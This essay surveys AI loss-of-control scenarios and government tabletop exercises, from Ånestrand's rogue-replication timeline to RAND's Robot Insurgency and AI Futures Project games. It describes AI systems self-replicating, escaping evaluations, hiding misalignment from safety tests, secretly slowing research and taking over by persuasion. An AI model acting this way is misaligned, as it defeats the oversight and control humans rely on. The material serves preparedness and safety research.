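Before writing the scenario, Ånestrand expected an escaped Agent-4 to try to avoid notice, because a frightened world might otherwise shut down every AI chip it could find. Agent-4 is much better placed than the earlier rogue AIs, since it can do AI research itself and doesn't have to wait for a leak. It also escapes into a world with black markets for stolen models, people used to working for AIs, and a million other rogue AIs for investigators to sort through.

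The United States and China respond by jointly building Consensus-1, an aligned superintelligence, and they begin replacing ordinary chips with secure ones that rogue AIs can't use. Agent-5 faces an opponent with far more resources, but either side could do the other terrible damage, so in early 2028 they negotiate. Agent-5 receives territory in space, and humans keep Earth. Earth divides into two "half-worlds" of roughly equal power, which expand into the solar system together while superintelligent AI enforces the treaty between them.

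This is a partial takeover, like the endings of the two AI Futures Project stories, but no company or government backs Agent-5. It is the successor to an escaped AI and wins recognition because removing it would be too dangerous. The political result is also more balanced than in those stories, because the two blocs in Ånestrand's scenario develop the decisive AI jointly, so neither has to trust the other's version.

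The last few months are the least convincing part. OpenBrain has only just discovered that it failed to align Agent-4, yet America and China align a much smarter AI within about half a year, during an emergency and with a hostile AI at large. In the AI Futures Project's variant, manufacturing enough special chips alone takes nearly a year. Ånestrand could reply that a year of weaker rogue AIs had given both countries a reason to start on secure hardware earlier. That would make the hardware schedule more believable, but it wouldn't explain how they solved alignment so quickly.

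### Where the numbers come from

The Rogue Replication Timeline has a supplement of six analyses. Three cover whether AIs can replicate, what could start the spread, and how large the rogue population would be. The other three cover how governments would regulate rogue AIs, whether OpenBrain could keep control of Agent-4, and policy preparation. The analysis of what could start the spread includes triggers other than a published model, so the story doesn't depend on one developer's decision. The analysis of population size estimates a saturation level, the point at which shortages and shutdowns make further growth difficult. In the scenario, the population is still below that level in November 2026.

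Ånestrand built the rest of the timeline on AI 2027, keeping most of its events and adjusting them for the presence of rogue AIs. For example, OpenBrain's net approval in April 2027 is −32%, compared with −28% in AI 2027, and 8% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, compared with 5%. These are small changes for a country with a million rogue AIs, a wave of cybercrime and protests of more than 50,000 people. Any errors in AI 2027's dates also carry over to this timeline.

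The population grows from 100,000 to a million in five months, doubling about every six weeks. It then reaches 1.7 million by the middle of the year, which implies a doubling time of around three months. This slowdown fits a population approaching a limit of a few million.

A million copies would also have to pay for their chips. If one H100 can run ten copies at once, they would need 100,000 H100s, ten times METR's threshold for dangerous scale. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, these would cost $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion a year, or 25 to 40 cents an hour per copy. A competent freelance programmer could easily earn that, but a million such jobs would be harder to find after many countries had outlawed paying rogue AIs. If each copy of Agent-2 needs its own chip, the cost rises to between $22 billion and $35 billion a year. Some of the money comes from military budgets,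 but at that cost a cap of a few million copies seems high.

The time needed to make copies hardly limits how fast a rogue AI can spread. Palisade Research published a simulator based on the success rates and copying times in Air and colleagues' experiments. According to the website Live in the Future, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours in the simulator under ideal conditions, a doubling time of less than an hour. Palisade calls this an upper bound and not a realistic forecast, because it assumes a ready supply of vulnerable machines. Ånestrand's rogue AIs multiply about a thousand times more slowly, so their growth must depend almost entirely on how fast they find chips and how fast people shut them down.

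### The first two checkpoints

Before writing the timeline, Ånestrand proposed in *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* publishing detailed scenarios, waiting a few months, seeing what came true and improving the method. By December 2026, both of the timeline's 2026 dates could be checked this way.

The timeline's forecasts of AI capabilities were fairly accurate. Ånestrand expected a model that could replicate across the cloud in early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, succeeded in most of Air and colleagues' copying trials. Small models with public weights also succeeded sometimes, so weights that could have started the spread were available in 2026, though the targets in these trials were easy.

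The spread itself apparently didn't happen. By early December nobody had publicly confirmed a single self-sustaining population of rogue AIs, let alone 100,000 copies. The lack of reports doesn't rule out a hidden population of that size, but Ånestrand describes a very visible one, with public panic, government teams hunting the AIs and thousands of copies attacking ports and power stations. In a forum discussion that year, even people who took the idea seriously disagreed about whether the first self-replicating agent that nobody could eradicate existed yet. One user predicted that it would exist by the end of 2026 and would hardly affect daily life. A second thought this was slightly too early, and a third gave a 30% chance that it had already happened.

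Some of the timeline's smaller details did turn up in reality. In the timeline, rogue AIs gather in online communities by November 2026, including some only for AIs. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, describes Moltbook, a forum supposedly reserved for AI agents that opened ten months earlier, in January 2026. Some of the posters turned out to be people pretending to be agents, but many of the exchanges were real.

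Some real AI agents also try to earn a living, but with less success than those in the story. In July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord posted an email from an AI agent on a platform called iLands, in which the agent said it was one of several hundred in the same position. It had been running for 12 days and had published three articles but earned nothing. It had 5,163 tokens left and was using about 168 a day, which gave it about another month. The agent isn't rogue, since it runs on a platform whose owners can presumably switch it off, but it was trying to do roughly what 70% of Ånestrand's AIs do.

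The most prominent real escape also began differently, with a leading company's own models during an evaluation rather than public models that somebody had released to make money. In July, according to *The Agents are Escaping*, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models.

Several things could explain why the predicted wave didn't arrive. A criminal with a capable agent can usually make more money by controlling it and keeping all the profit than by letting it loose. Criminals also want the same poorly secured chips that a rogue AI would, and one participant in the forum discussion thought they would take them long before any rogue AI did. Another expected the first self-replicating agent to steal access to models that cloud companies already run, because that is easier than installing a model on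 every new machine. Such an agent would consist of little more than its instructions and memories, and a company could cut it off by cancelling a stolen password.

Rogue AI populations may still emerge as Ånestrand predicted, but later. The timeline allowed only a few months after a capable model's release for the number of copies to reach 100,000. If the first rogue population appears in 2027, it will have better models to use than Ånestrand imagined for 2026, but governments and companies will also have better models for finding it.

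### Do weak rogue AIs lead to early cooperation?

Ånestrand attributes much of the happy ending to the rogue AIs. On this account, the constant crises keep politicians interested in working together, so the superpowers cooperate earlier and more sincerely than in AI 2027. Small disasters have had this effect before. The Morris worm, for example, led the US government to fund the first computer emergency response team. A country that had spent a year hunting weak AIs would also have trained investigators, a working system for monitoring compute and some idea of which officials to contact in Beijing. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, the federal institute facing ALICE is a week old and has none of these.

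But events in the timeline only partly support the claim. During the first year, the rogue AIs lead to tracking teams, identity checks and some monitoring, but the superpowers keep using autonomous agents to attack each other. After Agent-2 leaks, OpenBrain has less reason to keep it secret and releases it to the public in April 2027. Agent-4 arrives in the autumn of 2027, as it does in AI 2027, so fifteen months of rogue AIs don't appear to have delayed the most dangerous model. America and China start building a joint AI only after Agent-4 escapes, and one strong rogue AI that everyone knew about might have brought them together even without the weaker ones.

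One reader on LessWrong suggested a different response, in which OpenBrain would use its stronger models to test whether a competitor's public model was misaligned or useful to terrorists, and lobby for a ban if it was. This would benefit OpenBrain commercially, and the reader imagined the government confiscating the competitor's compute and selling it to OpenBrain. OpenBrain would be cooperating only with its own government, and other companies and countries would have good reason to distrust the test results.

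The rogue AIs may also be less responsible for the worst disasters than they seem. The terrorists in the story run their own copies of Agent-2 for their own purposes, and Ånestrand has pointed out elsewhere that terrorists may find it easier to adapt a publicly available model than to enlist a rogue one. If terrorists caused the engineered pandemic, it would be an argument for keeping dangerous weights secret, which is a different policy from hunting self-copying agents.

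People in AI safety have long argued about whether a dangerous AI would give any warning. Commenting on *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, one reader argued that it would not, because a superintelligent AI could foresee that people might bomb data centres or cut the power, and would cooperate until it was strong enough to win. Another expected a warning because current AIs are often overconfident and because monitoring has some chance of catching a misaligned one. Weak rogue AIs would settle part of this dispute, since they would act openly long before they could win, but the warning would mainly be about weak rogue AIs. A million copies of Agent-2 committing fraud would be very weak evidence about whether Agent-4, still inside OpenBrain and behaving well, is misaligned.

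*Dynamical Models of AI Governability*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tries to measure how informative such warnings are. It models the AI labour that builds future AIs as two competing pools, one that supports human oversight and one that undermines it. The misbehaviour that people observe usually rises along with the true amount, but the uncooperative AIs also weaken the monitoring, and every path that ends well has a counterpart that looks almost the same and ends badly. In the median failure, a fifth of AI behaviour is uncooperative about 1.4 years after AIs double the speed of AI development. The fastest failures take five months, which leaves little time to start preparing. The model covers AIs doing development work, not AIs that have escaped to rented servers, and EleutherAI describes it as rougher than normal academic work. Still, the paper concludes that governments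 and companies gain most from warnings if they have already prepared to act on them.

Hammond draws nearly the opposite lesson from weak rogue AIs. In *AI and Leviathan*, the early shocks are not fatal themselves, but they help to break the institutions that people will need when a truly dangerous AI arrives. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) later develops the political side of this, arguing that advanced AI could push countries towards either a despotic state with far greater powers of surveillance or an absent one that loses its authority to private groups. A campaign against rogue AIs could plausibly do either, since monitoring every large computer gives governments a powerful tool against their own citizens, and they look useless if they try and fail to remove a million criminal AIs.

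A frightening AI incident doesn't automatically lead people to agree on what to do about it, and July 2026 offers a small real example. In the same week as OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, a large coalition of technology companies signed an open letter defending powerful models with public weights. *The Agents are Escaping* considers the two events contradictory. But the letter argued that such models are essential for competition, innovation and cybersecurity, so its signatories could regard a hacking incident as another reason to give defenders good models. The companies had probably planned the letter before they heard about the breach, and one week is too short to judge a political response.

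The value of early preparation also depends on which defenses people prepare. In the timeline, identity checks designed for weaker models already fail against Agent-2, and they would be little use against Agent-4. Secure chips should hold up better, because an AI that can get past a cloud company's sales staff still can't run on chips that block it. Secure chips also take the longest to build, so an extra year of warning would help most with them.

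## RAND's Robot Insurgency and other crisis exercises with officials

In the Rogue Replication Timeline, governments know from the start that they are hunting rogue AIs. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise don't learn this until a week after the first deaths, when the AIs have already spread around the world. Before that, they have to advise the President without knowing whether the attacker is a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI.

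### Two meetings a week apart

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. The players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, its group of top officials, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Each player speaks for a department but doesn't have to imitate its actual head. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation from players, so RAND can easily repeat it with new groups.

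The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026, within about a year of the sessions. Players assume that technology and world politics have changed little and that the country still has its real-life weaknesses. They therefore can't rely on anything like the special chips or improved lie detector that help the humans in AI 2027.

In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It kills twenty-six people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks in other countries, but nobody can say who is responsible. The government is already weighing military options against states that might be involved and considering a shutdown of digital systems in case the attackers are AI agents.

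The players meet again a week later in the scenario. They learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer networks worldwide and taking over factories. Nobody controls the agents or knows their goals. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now. In at least two runs, RAND also asked them to work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

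### Who played

Most of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Smith and colleagues count 17 of the players as current or former officials, and seven of those as principals, the senior people who make decisions.

| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
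| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. RAND invited serving officials from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce.

Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. Any concern raised in all four runs was therefore raised by officials at least once, but a concern raised in only one run may have come from analysts who study AI. RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added others who had shown an interest in it, so a real Principals Committee would probably include more people who had hardly thought about rogue AI before the crisis.

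### Three suspects and three policies towards China

In every run, the players argued about who had carried out the attack. They couldn't leave the question for later, because the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. Smith and colleagues describe three of them:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
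| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly so that the AI can't spread | Essential partner |

The United States can't easily send forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help search both countries' networks. The choice between the two therefore depends more on attribution than on the death toll or the damage.

If the committee blamed China for something an AI had done, it could start a war with the country whose help it most needed. If it blamed an AI for something China had done, it might show China how American networks are defended and leave Taiwan exposed. An AI trying to make people fight each other could encourage the committee to blame China by attacking through Chinese servers. The agents in Robot Insurgency have no known motives, but in the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, Agent-4 and Deep-2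 try to provoke a war, and false evidence against China would be an easy way to do it.

Evidence about an AI-assisted attack can be confusing even when nobody has tampered with it. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan, describes a recent case in South Korea. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Axios attributes the theft to one person, but an investigator who found only part of the evidence could plausibly have suspected the Chinese government or an AI agent acting alone.

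The committee could wait for better evidence, but the danger of waiting depends on how fast the rogue agents are spreading. If they double in number every day, there will be 128 times as many after a week. If they double every six weeks, as they do early in Ånestrand's timeline, there will be only about 12% more. In the first turn, the players don't know which rate is closer to the truth, or even whether there are any rogue agents.

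In every run, the players worried about further attacks, and they said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. They would also accept more disruption to prevent another attack. A committee could therefore feel that it had to do something drastic even when it was too unsure to name a culprit.

Players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly. Some also wanted a way to tell a deliberate attack from an accident. That distinction would help even after investigators had traced the agents to a company or country, because an owner who had lost control of them by mistake would have good reason to help stop them.

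RAND's Societal Warfare games suggest that attribution can be slow even when the attacker is a state rather than a rogue AI. RAND's report covers seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response in time to be useful, because protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear lines of communication to the federal agencies that could help explain them.

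### Steps that help whoever is responsible

The players in Robot Insurgency couldn't settle who was to blame, so they looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever had attacked. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

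The name is slightly too generous, because these steps can do harm even though they don't depend on who the attacker is. Isolating a data centre cuts off every hospital and bank that relies on it, and if the attackers were somewhere else, the government has caused that damage for nothing. The players knew that their emergency measures would have serious side effects on the economy and society, and they asked for estimates of how large these would be.

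Some of these steps could also help with attribution. Better defences at a power station protect it but may reveal little about who is attacking. If engineers cut a data centre's outside connections but leave its machines running, they can see whether attacks from it stop, and they may find a copy of the agent on its servers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's decision to lock Agent-4's shared memory is a similarly limited step that leads to much better evidence.

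Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them, particularly once they knew it had gone rogue. A captured copy would be at least as valuable a week earlier, when it could show that China had not ordered the attack. But finding a copy on a server in Shanghai or Virginia wouldn't be enough to establish who was responsible, since rogue agents can rent or hack servers anywhere. Investigators would also need the copy's instructions, its memory and some record of who had started it.

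### What the players wanted and couldn't find

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Nobody in the meeting knew which robots, vehicles and control systems were most at risk, or how to switch off only those. Private companies own most of these machines and would have to cooperate. Many come from abroad, so the government would also need help from foreign manufacturers.

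Some players proposed building physical off switches into these products because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. In two runs, others raised security and civil rights concerns. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city could also help an attacker, or a government that wanted to stop a protest.

The players had a similar problem with infrastructure. They wanted to know which vulnerable systems to unplug before the attackers reached them, and the best starting point they could think of was the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list includes water, but it doesn't show which of the country's tens of thousands of local water systems to disconnect.

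After the second briefing, the players wanted several other things that they believed the country lacked:

- Trusted communications. A rogue AI that had spread this far would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network, so officials would need another way to reach companies and allies.
- Backups for finance, food and health care. Every group expected the agents to have damaged some systems too badly for people to recover them easily.
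- A channel to Beijing. Players in all four runs thought that Chinese cooperation would be vital and wanted the two governments to start talking about rogue AI before a crisis.
- A way to strike back. Ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- Options for deterring other states, which might take advantage while the United States was busy with the AI.
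- Rules of engagement for fighting something that isn't a person or a state and lives mainly in computer networks.

The first of these needs came up in only one run, yet all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and the public. Three of the groups may therefore have planned to coordinate over a network that the enemy controlled, without anyone pointing this out. An AI that could imitate voices might do more damage by joining the coordination calls than by blocking them.

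In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it through the crisis. But defensive AI needs data centres, and the players were trying to isolate any that might be infected. Someone would have to decide which data centres to trust, probably without much time to inspect them.

In two runs, the players disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought the threat was serious enough to call for a kind of civil defence, in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others thought vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed to recover. They agreed only that the government should have a message ready.

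Many players concluded that existing capabilities were inadequate and that responding effectively to a rogue AI might be almost impossible. They were judging a situation in which the AI had already spread worldwide, so their pessimism is weak evidence about whether people could stop one that had reached only a few servers. It better supports preparing early, since most of what they wanted would take years to build.

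### What RAND decided in advance

Before Robot Insurgency begins, RAND decides most of the factors that make a takeover attempt easy or hard to contain, though players can recommend any response.

People discover the AI through the damage it causes, after it has spread. No engineer notices a strange log first, and no company warns the White House that one of its models is missing. The exercise therefore skips the stage at which the humans in AI 2027 stop Agent-4, when it is still on its developer's servers and its developer can turn it off. By the second turn, the players face something closer to Ånestrand's million rogue AIs, except that these are killing people.

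The players spend the first turn arguing about who did it, and a briefing set a week later gives them the answer. They never learn what it would take to get that answer, and they never have to choose a policy towards China when the evidence is, say, 70% in favour of a rogue AI. A real government might face that uncertainty for months. It might also find that the categories overlap, for instance if Chinese intelligence had released the agents and then lost control of them.

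The agents in Robot Insurgency also never communicate, whereas Agent-4 bargains in the AI Futures Project's variant and ALICE calls the President with demands. The players had to guess what the agents wanted, and they asked for a better understanding of AI psychology. RAND's exercise can therefore end in a negotiated partial takeover only if the players find a way to contact the agents.

Robot Insurgency ends after the players have given their advice and reflected on it. Nobody rules on whether the shutdown works, whether China cooperates, or what the agents do when engineers start cutting cables, so the quality of a group's plan doesn't affect how the exercise ends. The exercise can reveal gaps in readiness, as RAND intended, but it provides no evidence about whether containment would succeed or how much control the AI would keep.

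Smith and colleagues planned to run the exercise again with some of these gaps filled. In one version the players could attribute the attack quickly, and in another the country would have better-protected infrastructure. RAND might also give players a finished response plan and ask them to criticise it. If groups with fast attribution made very different recommendations from groups without it, that would support the players' belief that it matters most, but it wouldn't show that their recommendations would work.

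RAND has since used the same format for other kinds of lost control. Its *Infinite Potential* volume on loss of control draws on five other scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, one about energy in Europe, one about energy in Korea, and one about companies and civil society. Players might have fewer suspects to consider in a crisis confined to one industry or region than in a simultaneous attack on the whole world.

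### A model the government had paid for

Attribution was less of an obstacle in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran for RAND Europe with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Fifteen to twenty senior officials took part in each of three countries (Germany, the Netherlands and France), probably about three times as many in total as in Robot Insurgency. These sessions are separate from the 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios that RAND ran on its Infinite Potential platform between October 2025 and February 2026.

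The officials play a Cabinet whose government has publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional leading AI model that criminals are using for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The Cabinet therefore knows which model and company are involved, and it has some leverage over the company. But acting against the developer would mean admitting that the government failed to supervise a project it paid for, and would damage what it had presented as a national asset.

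The officials also had no reliable way to test FlowGPT's capabilities independently, so they depended on a voluntary assessment by its developer, which had an obvious interest in making the risk look small.

In the second turn, another developer releases an open-weight model with equivalent capabilities and very few safeguards. Anyone can download it, so restricting FlowGPT no longer keeps those capabilities from criminals, and no company can switch off the copies. Neither model has goals of its own in the scenario, but the Cabinet is now in much the same position as a government facing an escaped AI, because it can't recall the weights and has to protect the targets instead.

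The officials spent much of their time debating when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine matter for the police and security agencies and become a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, so this debate took time away from the response. Unlike the players in Robot Insurgency, who didn't know who the attacker was, these officials knew which model was responsible. They still lost time over how serious the attacks were, so faster attribution wouldn't remove every cause of delay.

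The officials' proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restrictions are much less useful once the open-weight model is available, while simulated attacks can find weaknesses that criminals could exploit with either model. Ideally, national agencies would have run these simulations beforehand. The officials had no baseline assessment of which systems were exposed, so they couldn't decide which to protect first. The American players had roughly the same problem with their list of sectors.

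The officials also debated whether to share intelligence with only a few trusted allies or with many countries, including potential adversaries. Wider sharing helps more potential victims defend themselves but puts sources at greater risk. International cooperation was necessary because the models and attacks crossed borders, but negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. The officials preferred giving specific, practical advice to the people most at risk over issuing a general public warning or staying silent.

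Most of the priorities they named were preparations for the next crisis. They wanted to agree in advance on when an incident counts as a national emergency, test models without relying on the developer, and set up international arrangements that could start quickly. They also saw that a government that funds or buys AI can demand more information from its developers in return. Some saw the crisis itself as an opportunity to build lasting institutions with the attention and money it brought.

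### When nobody is sure that anything has happened

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, starts its simulation much earlier in the crisis than RAND does. Its players have no attack to respond to yet, only ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company may have lost control of a system. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session in Washington on 8 April 2025, held alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks.

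More information then arrives that makes the situation harder to understand. There are signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and China may have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Each of these can change the meaning of the first report. For example, an apparent loss of control could be sabotage, and a Chinese breakthrough would make the government more reluctant to stop the American company's work. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the second briefing removes the main uncertainty.

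IST also divided its players between American bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. The American teams therefore had to deal with people who had their own priorities, while RAND's single committee could only imagine what foreign governments would want.

The teams worked on how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system, and what the law would allow. Other questions dominated Robot Insurgency, where 26 deaths had already convinced everyone that a strong response was justified. When the only evidence is a doubtful report, an official who orders a company to shut down its best model may have to explain an expensive mistake, but waiting may lose the only opportunity to stop the AI before it copies itself elsewhere.

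One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a detailed response plan. These views are compatible, because a government can prepare for tasks that many crises share without predicting the crisis. It can decide in advance who may order a data centre offline and whom to call at each AI company. Both decisions would be useful whether the cause turned out to be an AI, a spy or a false alarm.

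Canadian officials tried a broader exercise in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a full day of scenario work. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately start assessing the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and could happen soon.

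IST later proposed a way for officials to judge uncertain evidence. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) say that the institute's two tabletop exercises on the subject confirmed a gap between AI researchers, who argue about the details of loss of control, and policymakers, who often don't know what the term means. The paper borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed signs of an approaching threat and raise the warning level as the signs accumulate. Its seven signs include deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

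- Level 0: nobody has observed any of the signs.
- Level 1: they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
- Level 3: several real incidents show a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread or cause measurable harm, a single case shows three or more signs, or there is evidence that an AI is deliberately hiding what it does.
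- Level 5: the means of control have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it.

A scale like this could save some of the time the European officials spent on definitions, but it is less helpful with attribution. The second turn of Robot Insurgency is clearly Level 5, but the first might be Level 4 if an AI caused the deaths, and wouldn't raise the level at all if terrorists caused them with ordinary hacking tools. The officials would have to identify the attacker before they could use the scale to decide how worried to be about AI. IST's own simulation has a similar difficulty, since a report that may be false doesn't fit neatly at any level.

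An AI that hides well would also keep the level low. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sensibly put evidence of deliberate concealment at Level 4, but officials get this evidence only when concealment fails. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team has suspicious test results for weeks before anyone can show that Agent-4 is lying, and most of the government knows nothing about them. Under this scheme, the country might stay at Level 1 or 2 for as long as the AI was easiest to shut down.

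### Who has the information?

When players couldn't judge the evidence, they often wanted help from private companies. In Robot Insurgency, they pointed out that most AI experts work outside government, so officials might need partnerships with AI companies to understand the attacking agents. They would also need data from the owners of the hacked networks. In Two Moonshots, another RAND scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already built it and wants immediate government support. Girven reports that players in the scenario's six runs wanted a credible way to check such technical claims.

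A company whose own agent has escaped knows more about that agent than anyone else, but it may be a poor witness because it also faces lawsuits, public anger and perhaps a forced shutdown. The players in Robot Insurgency don't know who made the agents, so they could easily turn to the company that made them for advice. A bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025 would address part of this problem. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it lists loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy might have to evaluate.

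The AI companies' own crisis planning starts from a scenario similar to the first turn of Robot Insurgency. Executives think the most likely event is a large cyberattack, according to an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan. They also expect an argument over blame, whether a swarm of rogue agents breaks out of a company's internal tests or a criminal finds a new use for a public model.

But Axios says their planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. In the first hours of a crisis like Robot Insurgency, officials would ask more practical questions, such as where each company's models were running and who could release the logs.

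## Games with open endings and what their results can show

RAND's players give advice but don't learn whether it would have worked. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, players face the consequences of their decisions, and one of them plays the AI.

### One player is the AI

Most of these games begin a few months before AI can do AI research without people, either in the world of AI 2027 or in a version of it moved to 2028, 2029 or 2030. The roles include the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community. The facilitator asks players to do what they think their character would really do. The story covers about a year in six or seven turns.

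The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in a game with about a dozen people and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, and Adler's character became more capable with each round. A roll of the dice gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. In other games, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a range of aligned, misaligned and mixed ones, or chooses them.

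The results depend heavily on this draw. If misaligned AIs always win, about half of the games will end in takeover when the organisers make half of the possible goals misaligned, and about 80% will when they make 80% misaligned. A count of takeovers therefore partly reflects what the organisers believed before the game. The outcomes of the games where the AI is misaligned are more informative.

Even then, as Adler admits, a person can't plan like a superintelligence. A real one might find a way out that no player would think of. The facilitator can make up for this by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but then the facilitator is deciding how strong the AI is.

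### How about 100 games went

Kokotajlo gave a rough tally of the AI Futures Project's exercises, about 100 by July 2026, in that month's 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the usual game, the United States and China race each other, the American companies race among themselves, and the President fights the companies for control. Other countries are slow to realize what is happening. The public gets very angry but achieves little. By the end, people have put superintelligent AIs in charge of so much that misaligned ones could easily take over. When the AI player has misaligned goals, the AIs often do take over.

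In one game, AIs at several companies openly warned that they might fail to align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. In another, misaligned AIs secretly slowed their research because they couldn't work out how to make their successors loyal to them. In that situation, people and a misaligned AI could both want a delay. AI 2027 leaves this possibility out because Agent-4 mostly solves the problem for itself.

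In these games, presidents often let the situation get out of control, then reverse course completely after a single incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre. They cooperate to shut everything down, but usually too late.

Three or four games stopped at nearly the same point. A rogue AI had escaped, which frightened governments into shutting down most of the world's data centres and starting again slowly under an international consortium. The AI was moving from one collection of laptops to another while police hunted for it. Meanwhile the United States, China or both were secretly running a faster project on a small number of smuggled chips.

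Nobody knows how these games would have ended, because the players ran out of time in each one. Kokotajlo thinks either side could win. The AI is the smartest mind on the planet, but it has too little compute for serious research and depends on human helpers whom it must protect from the police. The governments have nearly all the compute, but they are nervous and have to coordinate with each other.

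Of the endings Kokotajlo describes, this is the clearest case of an AI that people contain but do not eliminate. The covert projects may be more dangerous than the escaped AI, though, because a state hides them, they have steadier access to chips, and no outsider can check whether the AI they are building is aligned.

### The same game with a different country in charge

One player has described two of these games. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had these qualities instead and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

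The player explains the difference through bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because without one it will probably lose the race. If China proposes the pause, a president who isn't worried about takeover has little reason to agree, since the United States will probably win anyway and China has little to offer. In the game, China couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

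In these games, an AI could effectively take over by persuasion before it was superhumanly persuasive. Past a certain point, every important player needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. Even an AI that followed its developer's written rules could become dangerous, because people under its influence might rewrite the rules to suit it.

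In the second game, the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The AI sought power, but its ethical limits ruled out such behaviour. OpenBrain's researchers could catch Agent-4 lying about its research, but an AI that gains power by giving advice may never do anything so easy to identify, and each step towards takeover can look like an ordinary human decision.

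Two games can't establish that American leadership made the difference. Humans might have won under either government if the draw had given the AI friendlier goals, or if the players had been better. The bargaining argument is stronger than the score because people can examine it without playing, by asking what each country would lose if it refused.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The first of these games starts from roughly the same premise as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, before any AI has tried to take over.

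Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal works:

1. The two countries find the chips. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, and most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide. Customer records help to trace the rest. The scenario's writers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.
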